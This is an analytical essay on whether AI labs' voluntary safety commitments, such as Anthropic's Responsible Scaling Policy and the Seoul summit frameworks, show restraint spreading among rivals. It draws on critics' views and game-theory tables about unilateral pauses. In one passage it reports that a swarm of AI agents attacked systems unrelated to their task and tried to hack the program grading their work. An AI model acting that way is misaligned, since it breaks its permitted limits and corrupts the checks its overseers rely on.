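# AI labs' voluntary safety commitments as evidence on whether restraint spreads

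## What the labs promised and what would count as restraint spreading

A familiar question in arms control is whether rivals also hold back when one actor holds back on a dangerous technology. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have produced a small amount of evidence on it. In September 2023, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published a policy that tied its further development of AI to safety measures and promised to stop if those measures were missing. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count eleven other companies that have since adopted similar policies. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the promise to stop.

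One company appears to have made safety commitments first and the rest of the industry to have followed, at least for a while. Whether the other companies were really following its lead depends on which commitments they adopted and why.

### How a safety framework works

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached at the time. Its safety framework is its published policy on how it will assess and reduce severe risks from those models. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, or RSP. The idea came from METR, then called ARC Evals, an outside nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) proposes that a developer state in advance which model abilities its current protections can handle, and at what point it would be too dangerous to continue without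 better protections.

Such a policy works through if-then commitments, which are promises that if a model reaches a given capability, specified safeguards will already be in place. The level of capability that requires the safeguards is called a capability threshold.

In the first version of its policy, effective 19 September 2023, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. ASL-1 covered systems that plainly pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a program that only plays chess. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2, meaning that it showed early signs of dangerous knowledge but was too unreliable to be of much use to an attacker. A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines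 and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep itself running. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by the model. It promised to define ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model.

Each level came with two sets of safeguards. Deployment measures governed the use of a model by customers and by Anthropic's own staff. Containment measures mostly guarded against theft, and Anthropic could not continue training without them, because a stolen model can do harm even if its maker never released it. At ASL-3, the company promised enough security that criminal and terrorist groups would be unlikely to steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and that a state could do so only at significant expense.

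Anthropic also undertook to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build models exceeded its ability to meet the corresponding safeguards. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its statement to the British government, Anthropic called this pause commitment perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy and said that it was adopting the policy unilaterally. The RSP is therefore a case of unilateral restraint, at least on paper, because Anthropic promised to hold back without any assurance that rivals would do the same.

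Anthropic promised to test a model for next-level abilities each time its "effective compute" grew fourfold, and every three months regardless. Effective compute is roughly the computing power that training the model would have taken without later improvements in technique. The company aimed to set its tests to trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would reach the level that worried it. A model that just missed triggering one test could then grow at most fourfold before the next, and would still be a factor of 1.5 below the real threshold. After the first year, however, Anthropic (2026) conceded in its log of policy changes that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer, because its techniques could not support confident predictions of that kind.

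If a test tripped and the containment measures were ready, Anthropic would switch them on and continue training. If they were not ready, it would stop training and work out whether the test had been too cautious. If so, it would develop a better test and amend the policy, but if the danger was real, training would stay stopped until the safeguards existed. If a model was already well past the threshold, the company would immediately lock down the weights and convene its senior people, including the chief executive, to decide whether to delete them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

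Two provisions of Anthropic's policy dealt with the conduct of others. Anthropic measured a model's added danger against a world without other companies' language models, reasoning that a rival's dangerous model would not make its own acceptable. It also allowed itself to loosen its commitments substantially only in an "extreme emergency," such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and only in consultation with governments. METR's template was more permissive. METR worried that cautious developers would slow down while incautious ones rushed ahead, and its template suggested that a developer might keep going in some scenarios if it judged the risk from others unacceptably high, had exhausted other remedies, and openly acknowledged that its own scaling was no longer safe. An escape clause is wording of this sort, which lets a company relax its rules if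 a rival goes ahead without comparable safeguards.

In its launch post, Anthropic said it hoped that adoption across the leading companies might create a "race to the top," in which one company's good practice puts pressure on others to match or exceed it.

### One commitment, step by step

Anthropic's testing work began with the risk of biological weapons, which is also the worked example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Holden Karnofsky wrote the paper after helping METR develop the idea of if-then commitments, and he later led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of the RSP. He starts from the premise that few people have the expertise to make a biological weapon, and very few of those want to. A capable enough model could supply that expertise, removing the first limit.

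The "if" in an if-then commitment has to be specific enough to test. Karnofsky suggests a model whose coaching could give a malicious person a better than one-in-ten chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. This person would have a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise.

Testers can only approximate that experiment, because running it would involve making and releasing the weapon. They can ask volunteers to attempt comparable laboratory tasks with a harmless substitute. They can also have novices chat with a human expert, see where in the process advice helps most, and build simpler tests from the transcripts. Most testing in 2024 was simpler still and used questions strictly easier than the real task. A model that does badly on those is unlikely to be much of an adviser, but doing well doesn't show that it could be one. By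 early 2026 this had become a practical problem. In the post announcing its rewritten policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, though it could not make a strong argument that the risk was high either.

Two safeguards must then hold. The released model must reliably withhold the advice from determined users, which is difficult because people keep finding jailbreaks, phrasings that get round a model's refusals. The weights must also be kept from terrorists, because anyone who has them can undo the training that makes the model refuse. To meet the first requirement under Anthropic's 2023 RSP, a model had to withstand an attack by world-class experts, lasting at least many dozens of hours per topic, before release.

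A developer that cannot provide both safeguards should not release the model or even store it. Karnofsky adds that this likely means pausing further development once there are warning signs that the threshold is near. Until then, an if-then commitment requires some testing and security work, but a pause could lose the company its place in the market.

### The record in dates

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers the frameworks up to December 2025. In 2026 the debate turned to pacing, which means deliberately slowing how fast frontier models become more capable. Employees of the leading companies raised it in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive then set out a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), and *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) reported that two competitors supported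 it. At the end of November, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported a delay in training at Anthropic.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic's first RSP takes effect | Anthropic |
| Late 2023 | OpenAI publishes a beta version of its own framework | Carnegie Endowment |
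| May 2024 | Sixteen companies agree at the AI Seoul Summit to publish frameworks | METR |
| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic's second RSP takes effect | Anthropic |
| May 2025 | Anthropic activates its ASL-3 safeguards | Anthropic |
| December 2025 | METR counts twelve companies with published frameworks | METR |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic's third RSP takes effect, without the pause commitment | Williams and Freund |
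| July 2026 | 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies ask the US government to support work on tools for pacing | *Pacing the Frontier* |
| September 2026 | Dario Amodei calls for pacing; Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk back him | Amodei; Murphy |
| 30 November 2026 | OpenAI proposes limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people | OpenAI |
| 30 November 2026 | Axios reports Amodei's disclosure of a training delay at Anthropic | Lotz |

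### Documents, binding rules and costly conduct

Much of the disagreement about this record comes from people using "spread" to mean different things. One company can adopt another's document, adopt a rule that would require it to sacrifice something, or actually make the sacrifice. These are not equally good evidence that restraint spreads.

A company can easily publish a framework that describes what it already does and leaves it free to do whatever it likes next. All twelve frameworks in METR's count describe safeguards for released models, but METR found conditions for halting development in only eight of them.

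A rule is better evidence if, once triggered, it would make the company give up time or revenue that it would otherwise have kept. Much also depends on who decides that the rule has been triggered, and on whether the company can rewrite it first. Anthropic held both powers, though any change required its board's approval and consultation with its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the directors. In the online discussion of *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, one commenter credited the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) as a likely catalyst for other companies' policies, but argued that it did not strictly require a pause and that Anthropic would probably not pause in practice. The criticism of the wording seems too harsh. Anthropic did write that it committed to pause, and in the second version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024),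 it summarized the original as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The doubt about practice was fair, though, and could not have been settled from the text.

The original question is about whether companies give something up for safety, such as by starting a training run late, leaving a finished model unreleased, or spending money on security no customer will notice. Outsiders can mistake other motives for restraint, because a company may also delay a run when its chips have not arrived or hold back a model when it fears a lawsuit. The strongest evidence that restraint spreads would be a company making a sacrifice for safety that it could have avoided, followed by a rival making a similar one. Anthropic's training delay may be an example of the first step.

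Voluntary frameworks can also have large effects by influencing law. Anthropic points out that California, New York and the European Union now require frontier developers to publish frameworks, and it credits the voluntary ones with helping to inform those rules. If that is right, it matters a great deal for safety. But a company that obeys a law is not following a rival's example, so the two should be counted separately.

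The order of events can also mislead. Matching means that a rival adopts a restraint after another actor has adopted it, whatever the reason. The reason might be imitation, the competitive pressure that Anthropic hoped for, or a common cause, meaning an outside event or pressure that leads several companies to act alike without copying one another. The origins of the RSP show how hard it is to distinguish one company's influence on another from a common cause. Anthropic wrote it in the spirit of METR's framework and of policy proposals then emerging in Britain, the EU and the United States, two months after it and other companies had made voluntary commitments to the White House. METR was consulting with several parties at the time, and thought it realistic to hope that more than one developer would have a reasonably strong policy within a few months. OpenAI might have published its framework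 on much the same schedule even if Anthropic had published nothing that September, and dates alone cannot rule that out. Shared wording or accounts from inside the companies would help, but the best evidence would be a case in which one company acted while the outside pressure did not change.

Governments face a version of the same problem. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review that recommends a conditional treaty, notes that many existing initiatives rest on voluntary commitments or broad principles. A country considering whether to restrain its own AI developers before any treaty exists has to guess how other countries will respond. If restraint tends to spread, going first is less of a disadvantage than it looks, because rivals slow down too. If other countries only publish similar commitments without slowing down, the country gets whatever safety its own caution provides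 but falls behind. It might then do better with a competitor-contingent commitment, a promise that applies only when rivals meet a stated condition, together with some means of checking that they do. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* say that companies and countries alike are under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. Amodei's plan starts with a step that Anthropic takes by itself, moves on to coordination among companies in democratic countries, and reaches authoritarian governments last, where he expects verification to be a serious challenge.

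## Three views of what the spread shows

Amodei's pacing plan begins with a step Anthropic takes alone, partly because he believes other companies respond to a good example. Some of Anthropic's critics conclude from the same record that rivals copied its promises only while the promises required little sacrifice. Others think companies mostly respond to governments, laws and shared dangers, and would have acted much the same without Anthropic.

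### The race to the top

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the chance of an AI disaster depends on how developers build their models, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll. A careful company could therefore lower the risk from its own models and, if others copied it, from theirs too. He expected rivals to adopt safety techniques once Anthropic published them, and to improve their practices to avoid losing talented staff. He says explicitly that the race to the top does not mean building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

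Recruitment is the channel he describes in most detail. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and by his account many came because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. Whenever one of them accepts, he tells them, "please tell the companies you turned down that you chose Anthropic because of X." He reports that once a few have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in X. This is plausible, since AI companies compete hard for a small pool of researchers and losing a few hires can hurt.

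Amodei says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, though he gives no examples. Presumably a business customer can ask one supplier for a safeguard that another already offers, and a journalist can ask why only one of them publishes its test results. Amodei compares all this to Adam Smith's invisible hand, and thinks people underestimate how strong it is because nobody coordinates it.

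The last channel is law. Anthropic hoped from the start that policies like its own would become voluntary industry standards or inform legislation. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of the RSP, has said that policymakers, in his experience, find it much easier to require something developers already do, because they care a great deal about whether a safeguard is feasible without slowing the industry down. A law also binds companies that don't care what recruits or journalists think of them.

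Anthropic cites OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's adoption of broadly similar frameworks within months as evidence that the theory worked. It adds that some companies have since built classifiers, which are filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs, to block help with biological weapons, much as Anthropic did under ASL-3. The classifiers are the more interesting evidence because they take work to build and run, and they annoy customers when they block harmless requests. A company that only wanted to look responsible would have had easier options.

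Karnofsky's version of the theory depends less on rivals' wish to look good. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a podcast interview recorded in July 2025, he argues that a frontier company can work on a safety measure until it is cheap and practical, at which point competitors have little reason to refuse it. His example is Anthropic's classifiers, which took the company a good deal of effort to get working and then more to make affordable. He used to expect companies to compete over the wording of their policies, but he now expects a few committed employees at one company to do something good and other companies to match whatever part of it outsiders can see.

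Amodei's recruiting story has obvious limits. He names neither the practice nor the companies, and a company that becomes "much more interested" in a practice has not yet adopted it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, likes the tactic but points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that candidates may mention the practice only to seem a good cultural fit at Anthropic. Rivals would then overestimate how much recruits care about it. That might do no harm for a while, but the pressure on rivals would presumably weaken once they noticed.

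Mowshowitz's larger complaint is that rivals copy Anthropic's speed along with its safeguards. Amodei partly concedes this, saying that the race to the top works better for the company in the lead, though it still works to some extent from behind, and that being ahead accelerates the whole field. If Anthropic's practices were good enough to make AI safe, spreading them might justify a faster race. Mowshowitz thinks they are woefully inadequate, in which case slightly better safeguards aren't worth the added speed.

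Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes a similar objection to a fallback plan defended by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which safety-minded companies race ahead and use their lead to work on making AI safe. *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin 2026) argues that this is in practice the same plan as that of people who openly want to dominate. Amodei would say that he isn't proposing such a race, but a rival deciding how fast to go sees a competitor with a lead, whatever that competitor intends to do with it.

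### Promises that hold while they are cheap

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic's original pause commitment did not bind the company to pause under certain conditions, because it could change those conditions whenever it liked. In his view, a pause depended on whether Anthropic's leaders thought it was a good idea, because if they did not, they would rewrite the policy.

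This matters because not everybody understood the policy that way, as evidence collected by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* suggests. When a critic complained that the policy left unclear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and quoted the pause commitment. Habryka says that employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy would hold Anthropic to its commitments even if it later wanted to abandon them, and that they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers.

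Hubinger has since said he meant only that the policy drew clear lines, and that he never said they would stay fixed. That is a fair reading of his one comment, but it does not explain the conversations Habryka remembers. Karnofsky cannot recall hearing such assurances.

Habryka also argues that Anthropic's employees benefited from the promise immediately, because critics left them alone and working there became more respectable among people worried about AI. Any sacrifice would come years later, if at all. If he is right, other companies had the same reason to make similar promises, and one would expect the promises to spread quickly and then be weakened or dropped when keeping them required sacrifice. Hubinger had predicted a substantial chance that the commitments would at some point force a pause. Habryka set up a prediction market on it, and by April 2026 the market probability was about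 zero.

Another critic, Ruben Bloom, points to a similar earlier case. In 2022, Anthropic employees told him that the company was committed to not advancing the frontier of AI capabilities. Anthropic later did advance it, and by then the RSP had replaced that commitment as the reason to worry less. Mowshowitz allows that nobody may have strictly promised to stay behind the frontier, but he thinks Anthropic should have known that many people believed it would and were making career decisions on that basis.

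Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn that advanced AI could cause human extinction, said that he had never had any confidence in the policy. He asked others to update their views and "not always be surprised in the same direction." A correct forecast would be decent evidence for his view of companies in general, but a reader who searched for an earlier public prediction could not find one. Habryka remembers Yudkowsky making such predictions aloud in 2024 in front of thirty or more people, but those who were not there have less evidence that he did.

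Neither Habryka nor Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should have paused merely because it had said it would. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and thinks abandoning it was right, though he still wants people to hold Anthropic accountable for the broken promise. Mowshowitz prefers an open retraction to a quiet breach, but he worries about future promises. From now on, he writes, "there are no commitments, only statements of intent," and he expects other companies to be less willing to make sacrifices after watching Anthropic endorse the logic of racing. He puts more hope in stands that a company takes on the spot, such as Anthropic's in its dispute with the US Department of War, than in promises to take a stand later. He also promised to say publicly that he had been wrong if Anthropic ever made an important sacrifice by pausing for an extended period.

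A promise can have value even when its author can rewrite it, and sceptics who deny this go too far. Rewriting the RSP was painful and took a year from when Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025 to when it took effect. He also believes that without something like the RSP, Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks on chemical and biological weapons, because the work needed cooperation from many departments that had other priorities.

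Such a promise seems to hold as long as keeping it is less of a burden than the embarrassment and internal trouble of changing it. Building classifiers was apparently a small enough burden, but the next level of safeguards was not. Karnofsky saw no plausible way for Anthropic to protect its models from state-backed attackers in time without pausing, possibly for years, or slowing down so much that it amounted to a pause. The sceptics therefore have a strong case about the pause but a weaker one about the rest of the document.

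### Pressure from outside

A company may also hold back because of conditions that affect the whole industry. Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, thinks that regulation determines which uses of a technology are profitable. Without it, he writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), "the arc of any emerging technology bends toward money." He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom. But he does not want the industry to police itself under Anthropic's leadership while Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell its shares to the public. If he is right about incentives, Anthropic and OpenAI resemble each other mainly because they face the same investors and the same laws.

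Some of the best evidence for this account comes from Anthropic. When it dropped the pause commitment, it blamed ambiguous test results, a political climate hostile to regulation, and safeguards that one company could hardly achieve alone. It cited a report by RAND, an American research institute that judged security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible" and thought it would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic had hoped that by the time its models became that dangerous, the world would see the danger and governments would be ready to act. Hubinger now says people should put less weight on the original theory, because it always depended on these policies turning into regulation.

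Anthropic's commitments weakened after governments lost interest, as we would expect if government interest had been sustaining them. But Habryka would also expect them to weaken, because they were becoming more burdensome to keep at the same time. We can't tell from the retreat of February 2026 whether the loss of government interest or the growing burden mattered more.

Shared danger is the other outside pressure. In September 2026, Amodei gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. AI had begun to speed up AI research, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded their work. He argued that every frontier company should behave as if the incident had happened to it. Neither reason involved a rival's good example. When he announced that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators, he also called on governments to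 make the other companies do the same. He evidently did not want to rely on the race to the top here, though he strongly believes in it.

### What Karnofsky wanted, and why he thinks companies race

Karnofsky agrees with part of each account, and his view deserves close attention because he helped design these policies. He also acknowledges that he has a large personal stake, since he works at Anthropic and is married to its president.

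In February 2026, he wrote that in 2023 he had hoped companies would work hard on safeguards because falling short of their own published standard would embarrass them. He had also hoped that governments could later require the practices that worked, and that companies and policymakers would come closer to agreeing on the dangers and how to reduce them. He wrote that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal. He thought it possible that a few companies far ahead of the rest could slow AI down somewhat, but none of his other hopes depended on it. He also wrote that he had never wanted responsible companies to slow down alone while others carried on.

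Critics replied that Karnofsky's own 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment described if-then commitments as including a delay in development if needed. Karnofsky answered that he had always looked to government action in his writing, and had generally discussed escape clauses too. Both descriptions of the paper are accurate. But the escape clause it suggested covered a case where a less careful developer was close to building a more capable model, so a reader could reasonably have expected a company with a comfortable lead to pause. Habryka exempts Karnofsky from the charge of misleading people, and Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

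The deeper disagreement is about what rivals want. Many people who worry about AI see the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company would like to slow down but none dares to go first. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that this explains almost nothing, because too many people in the industry do not believe in the risks or do not mind them. Some, he said, might happily accept a 10 percent chance of destroying the world for a 10 percent chance of building the most successful business in history. If Anthropic slowed down, he expects that such rivals would say, "This is awesome! Now we have a better chance of winning." He compares the situation to being in the wilderness with tigers, where fighting back is not defecting in a prisoner's dilemma. Even if everyone who shared his fears left the industry, he thinks progress would slow only slightly.

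His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that around 2019 to 2021 the field had only a few serious companies, all led by people with real worries about AI, so a slowdown by one might have slowed the others. Karnofsky agreed that it would have helped more then, but doubted that the effect would have been large. Wiblin also suggested that some executives might be more frightened than they let on. Karnofsky said that this did not match what he heard in private, and that he would be embarrassed if everyone turned out to be secretly wishing for a slowdown. He added that he would be very surprised if Elon Musk or Mark Zuckerberg were. Fourteen months later, as Karpf notes, Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman responded favourably to Amodei's proposal to slow down. This is some evidence against Karnofsky's prediction, at least about Musk, but it does not refute it, because a favourable response does not commit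 Musk to anything.

Karnofsky's imagined rivals also welcome the pause because it would send them recruits who want to work at the frontier and win. Amodei favours recruiting as a way for restraint to spread, since a company that adopts a popular safety practice may attract researchers from its competitors. But a company that stops building frontier models may lose researchers to them.

### What a pause does in three different games

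Game theory helps show what Karnofsky is denying. Suppose one leader and one rival can each pause or race. Each cell in the tables below gives the leader's payoff first and the rival's second, and higher numbers are better. The numbers are invented, and for most purposes only their order matters.

In a prisoner's dilemma, both companies prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but each does best by racing while the other pauses.

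| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Leader races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The rival does better by racing whether the leader pauses (4 rather than 3) or races (1 rather than 0). If both start out racing and the leader pauses alone, the leader drops from 1 to 0 and loses its lead to the rival, which rises from 1 to 4. But both companies would sign an enforceable agreement to pause, because each would go from 1 to 3.

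Companies that face the same choice repeatedly can sometimes keep a truce without enforcement. Suppose they choose every month, can see what the other does, and value next month's payoff at a fraction *d* of this month's. Each pauses until the other races, then races forever. Pausing forever is worth 3/(1 − *d*). Breaking the truce is worth 4 now and 1 a month afterwards, or 4 + *d*/(1 − *d*). The truce holds if *d* is at least one-third. Companies that expect the race to end soon may not meet this condition, because they would have little time left to suffer from retaliation.

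In an assurance game, each company wants to pause if the other does, and fears only being the one that stops alone.

| Assurance game | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Leader races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Here, unilateral restraint can work. If the leader visibly pauses and the rival expects the pause to last, the rival's best reply is to pause too, because pausing gives it 4 and racing gives it 3. If the leader has only promised to pause, the rival needs some confidence in the promise. Let *p* be the rival's estimate of the chance that the leader will pause. Pausing gives the rival 4*p* on average, while racing gives it 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so it should pause only if *p* is more than two-thirds.

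Habryka's complaint therefore matters most in an assurance game. If the leader can rewrite its promise, *p* may stay below two-thirds, and then two companies that both want to pause will race. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma above, the rival would race even if the promise to pause were perfectly credible.

Karnofsky describes a rival that likes racing more than it fears the consequences. The next table keeps the leader's payoffs from the assurance game but changes the rival's.

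| Rival that wants to race | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 4, 1 | 0, 4 |
| Leader races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The rival races whatever the leader does. If the leader pauses alone, its payoff falls from 2 to 0 and the rival's rises from 2 to 4. A rival in a prisoner's dilemma would also be delighted to see the leader stop, so the "This is awesome" line does not prove Karnofsky's point by itself. But unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, this rival gets 2 from a joint race and only 1 from a joint pause, so it would refuse even a perfectly enforceable agreement to pause. Karnofsky's more important claim is that many rivals do not want a general slowdown.

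Outside pressure could still persuade such a rival to pause. With these numbers, a government would have to penalize racing by more than 3 to make pausing the rival's better choice while the leader pauses. In the prisoner's dilemma, a penalty of just over 1 would be enough. A frightening accident could also change the rival's mind about how bad a joint race would be. If the rival's payoffs became similar to the leader's, the companies would be in an assurance game, and the leader's pause would give the rival a reason to pause too.

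The real industry has more than two companies, and they may not all want the same thing. Three cautious companies might be willing to pause together but unable to because a fourth, which wants to race, is close behind. How much the fourth company matters depends on how far ahead the other three are. Karnofsky thinks at least some companies not far behind the frontier would treat a pause as an opportunity.

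None of these tables describes a safeguard that attracts recruits or reassures customers. A company that gains from such a safeguard will adopt it whatever its rivals do. Amodei could therefore be right about most safety practices and Karnofsky about pauses.

### A pause that ends if nobody follows

In late 2026, the argument turned to whether a company should stop on its own. *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) defends SURA, or "stop unilaterally and raise awareness," against Alexander's criticism. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply in which Alexander's first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause that the most safety-minded companies arrange among themselves. This order makes sense if some companies are in an assurance game with each other and the rest will stop only if forced.

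Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, thinks Alexander attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a better, reversible version. The company stops frontier training, moves its staff to safety research and products, and resumes training if nobody else pauses. It can also define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with competitors.

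The assurance-game numbers show why this might be attractive. If they are monthly payoffs over ten months and both companies start out racing, a leader that keeps racing collects 20. If the leader pauses for a month and the rival then joins, the leader gets nothing in the first month and 4 in each of the other nine, for a total of 36. If the rival keeps racing, the leader resumes after a month and ends up with 18. The trial is worth making if the chance that the rival joins is better than one in nine.

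That calculation assumes that a failed pause does no lasting harm, which Karnofsky would dispute. He expected that, in the political climate of early 2026, a company that stopped to raise the alarm would look deluded, while its competitors would find it easier to raise money and hire. If a failed pause loses the leader one more point in each of the remaining nine months, its total falls from 18 to 9, and the chance that the rival joins must be above about 41 percent for the pause to be worthwhile. Irving and Karnofsky therefore disagree partly about how likely it is that somebody follows and how much damage is done if nobody does, and neither has measured these.

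Irving doubts that it is easier to get a company to promise to pause only if its rivals do, even though such a promise might seem safer for the company. The company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals were doing and how they would respond, and he thinks companies seldom do that. Karnofsky disagrees with Irving about unilateral pauses but has a similar worry about conditional ones. Anthropic can hardly tell how good its competitors' safeguards are, so a promise tied to them could force it to make a large sacrifice that nobody thinks is wise.

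In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to signal seriousness to the Chinese government, and then trying very hard to negotiate a slowdown. Development would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless.

### The factual disagreements

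Much of this dispute is about values and strategy, but some of it turns on things that companies did or did not do:

- Did other companies adopt safety frameworks because Anthropic had, or because governments were asking all of them for something similar?
- Which parts did they copy? If rivals took the testing and the reporting but left out any duty to stop, the sceptics have the better explanation.
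- What happened to the promises when competitors pressed ahead? A company that kept an expensive promise for a long time would count against the sceptics, even if it had the power to rewrite it.
- Did any rival match a safeguard, a restricted release or an outside inspection that cost it time or money, before a law required it?
- Do the leaders of rival companies want a joint slowdown? Karnofsky said in 2025 that many do not. What Altman, Musk and others did after endorsing one is better evidence than the endorsement.
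- Did any of this reach Chinese companies? They answer to a different government and are less exposed to Anthropic's recruits and customers, so both example and Western regulation should have a weaker hold on them.

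## What caused other companies to adopt similar policies

Eleven companies published safety frameworks after Anthropic did. Seven published theirs around the same government deadline, the Paris AI summit of February 2025, almost seventeen months after Anthropic's policy. The other four published before then, and they include OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the two companies Anthropic names as its followers.

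### Twelve frameworks and three summits

Governments held three international AI summits while the frameworks were spreading. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, and co-hosted the second with South Korea in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. The third opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The table shows where the twelve frameworks on METR's list fall relative to these dates.

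| Company | Framework published | Nearest summit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19 September 2023 | Six weeks before Bletchley |
| OpenAI | 18 December 2023 | Almost seven weeks after Bletchley |
| Google DeepMind | 17 May 2024 | Four days before Seoul |
| Naver | Mid-2024 | Between Seoul and Paris |
| Magic | Mid-2024 | Between Seoul and Paris |
| Meta | February 2025 | Paris |
| G42 | February 2025 | Paris |
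| Cohere | February 2025 | Paris |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Paris |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Paris |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft) | Paris |
| NVIDIA | By March 2025 | Paris |

When METR first surveyed the frameworks in August 2024, it compared only the three that predated the Seoul summit. By March 2025, it had twelve to compare, and some of the files it links to are dated. Cohere's file name includes "february-2025", and xAI's file is a draft marked 20 February. Amazon's file name ends in "2-7-final-2-9", which looks like a last revision just before the Paris summit. NVIDIA's framework is harder to date precisely.

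Of the eleven companies that followed Anthropic, seven apparently published their policies in February or March 2025, or six if NVIDIA published slightly earlier. If the eleven had picked dates at random from the period between Anthropic's publication and the end of March 2025, a little over eighteen months, about one would have published in those two months.

The spread then stopped. METR still listed the same twelve companies in December 2025, and Williams and Freund still counted eleven followers in early 2026. The French company Mistral AI and several others had promised a framework but not produced one. If companies had been adopting frameworks mainly because recruits and customers rewarded them for it, a few of these should have followed through in the year after the Paris summit.

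### What the companies promised in Seoul

The Paris deadline came from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Britain and South Korea announced on the first day of the Seoul summit. The sixteen original signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. Magic, NVIDIA and the Chinese companies 01.AI and MiniMax joined later. According to the UK government's page, new signatories were added on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened.

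In the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each signatory promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the Paris summit. Each company would assess the risks of its frontier models before deploying them and, "as appropriate," before and during training. It would set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explain how it had chosen them, and give specific examples. It would also describe the safeguards that would keep risks below those thresholds, including security for the weights of unreleased models, and the steps it would take if a model reached a threshold.

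The strongest clause applies when a company cannot bring a model's risks below its thresholds. Signatories then "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all." This is effectively a commitment to pause, and twenty companies had signed it by early 2025. The most demanding part of Anthropic's policy had therefore spread widely, at least as a written commitment.

The clause was less demanding than it sounds because each company set its own thresholds. Signatories were to take input from "trusted actors," including their home governments as appropriate, but nobody else had to approve the thresholds. Each company also judged for itself whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards were good enough. A company that set its thresholds high enough could sign the clause without expecting ever to have to stop.

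The remaining commitments covered accountability and openness. Signatories would assign responsibility and resources for the work internally, report publicly on how they were carrying it out, and explain what part outsiders played. They could withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit, but would still share more with trusted actors such as their home governments. They could also change their approach if they publicly explained the change.

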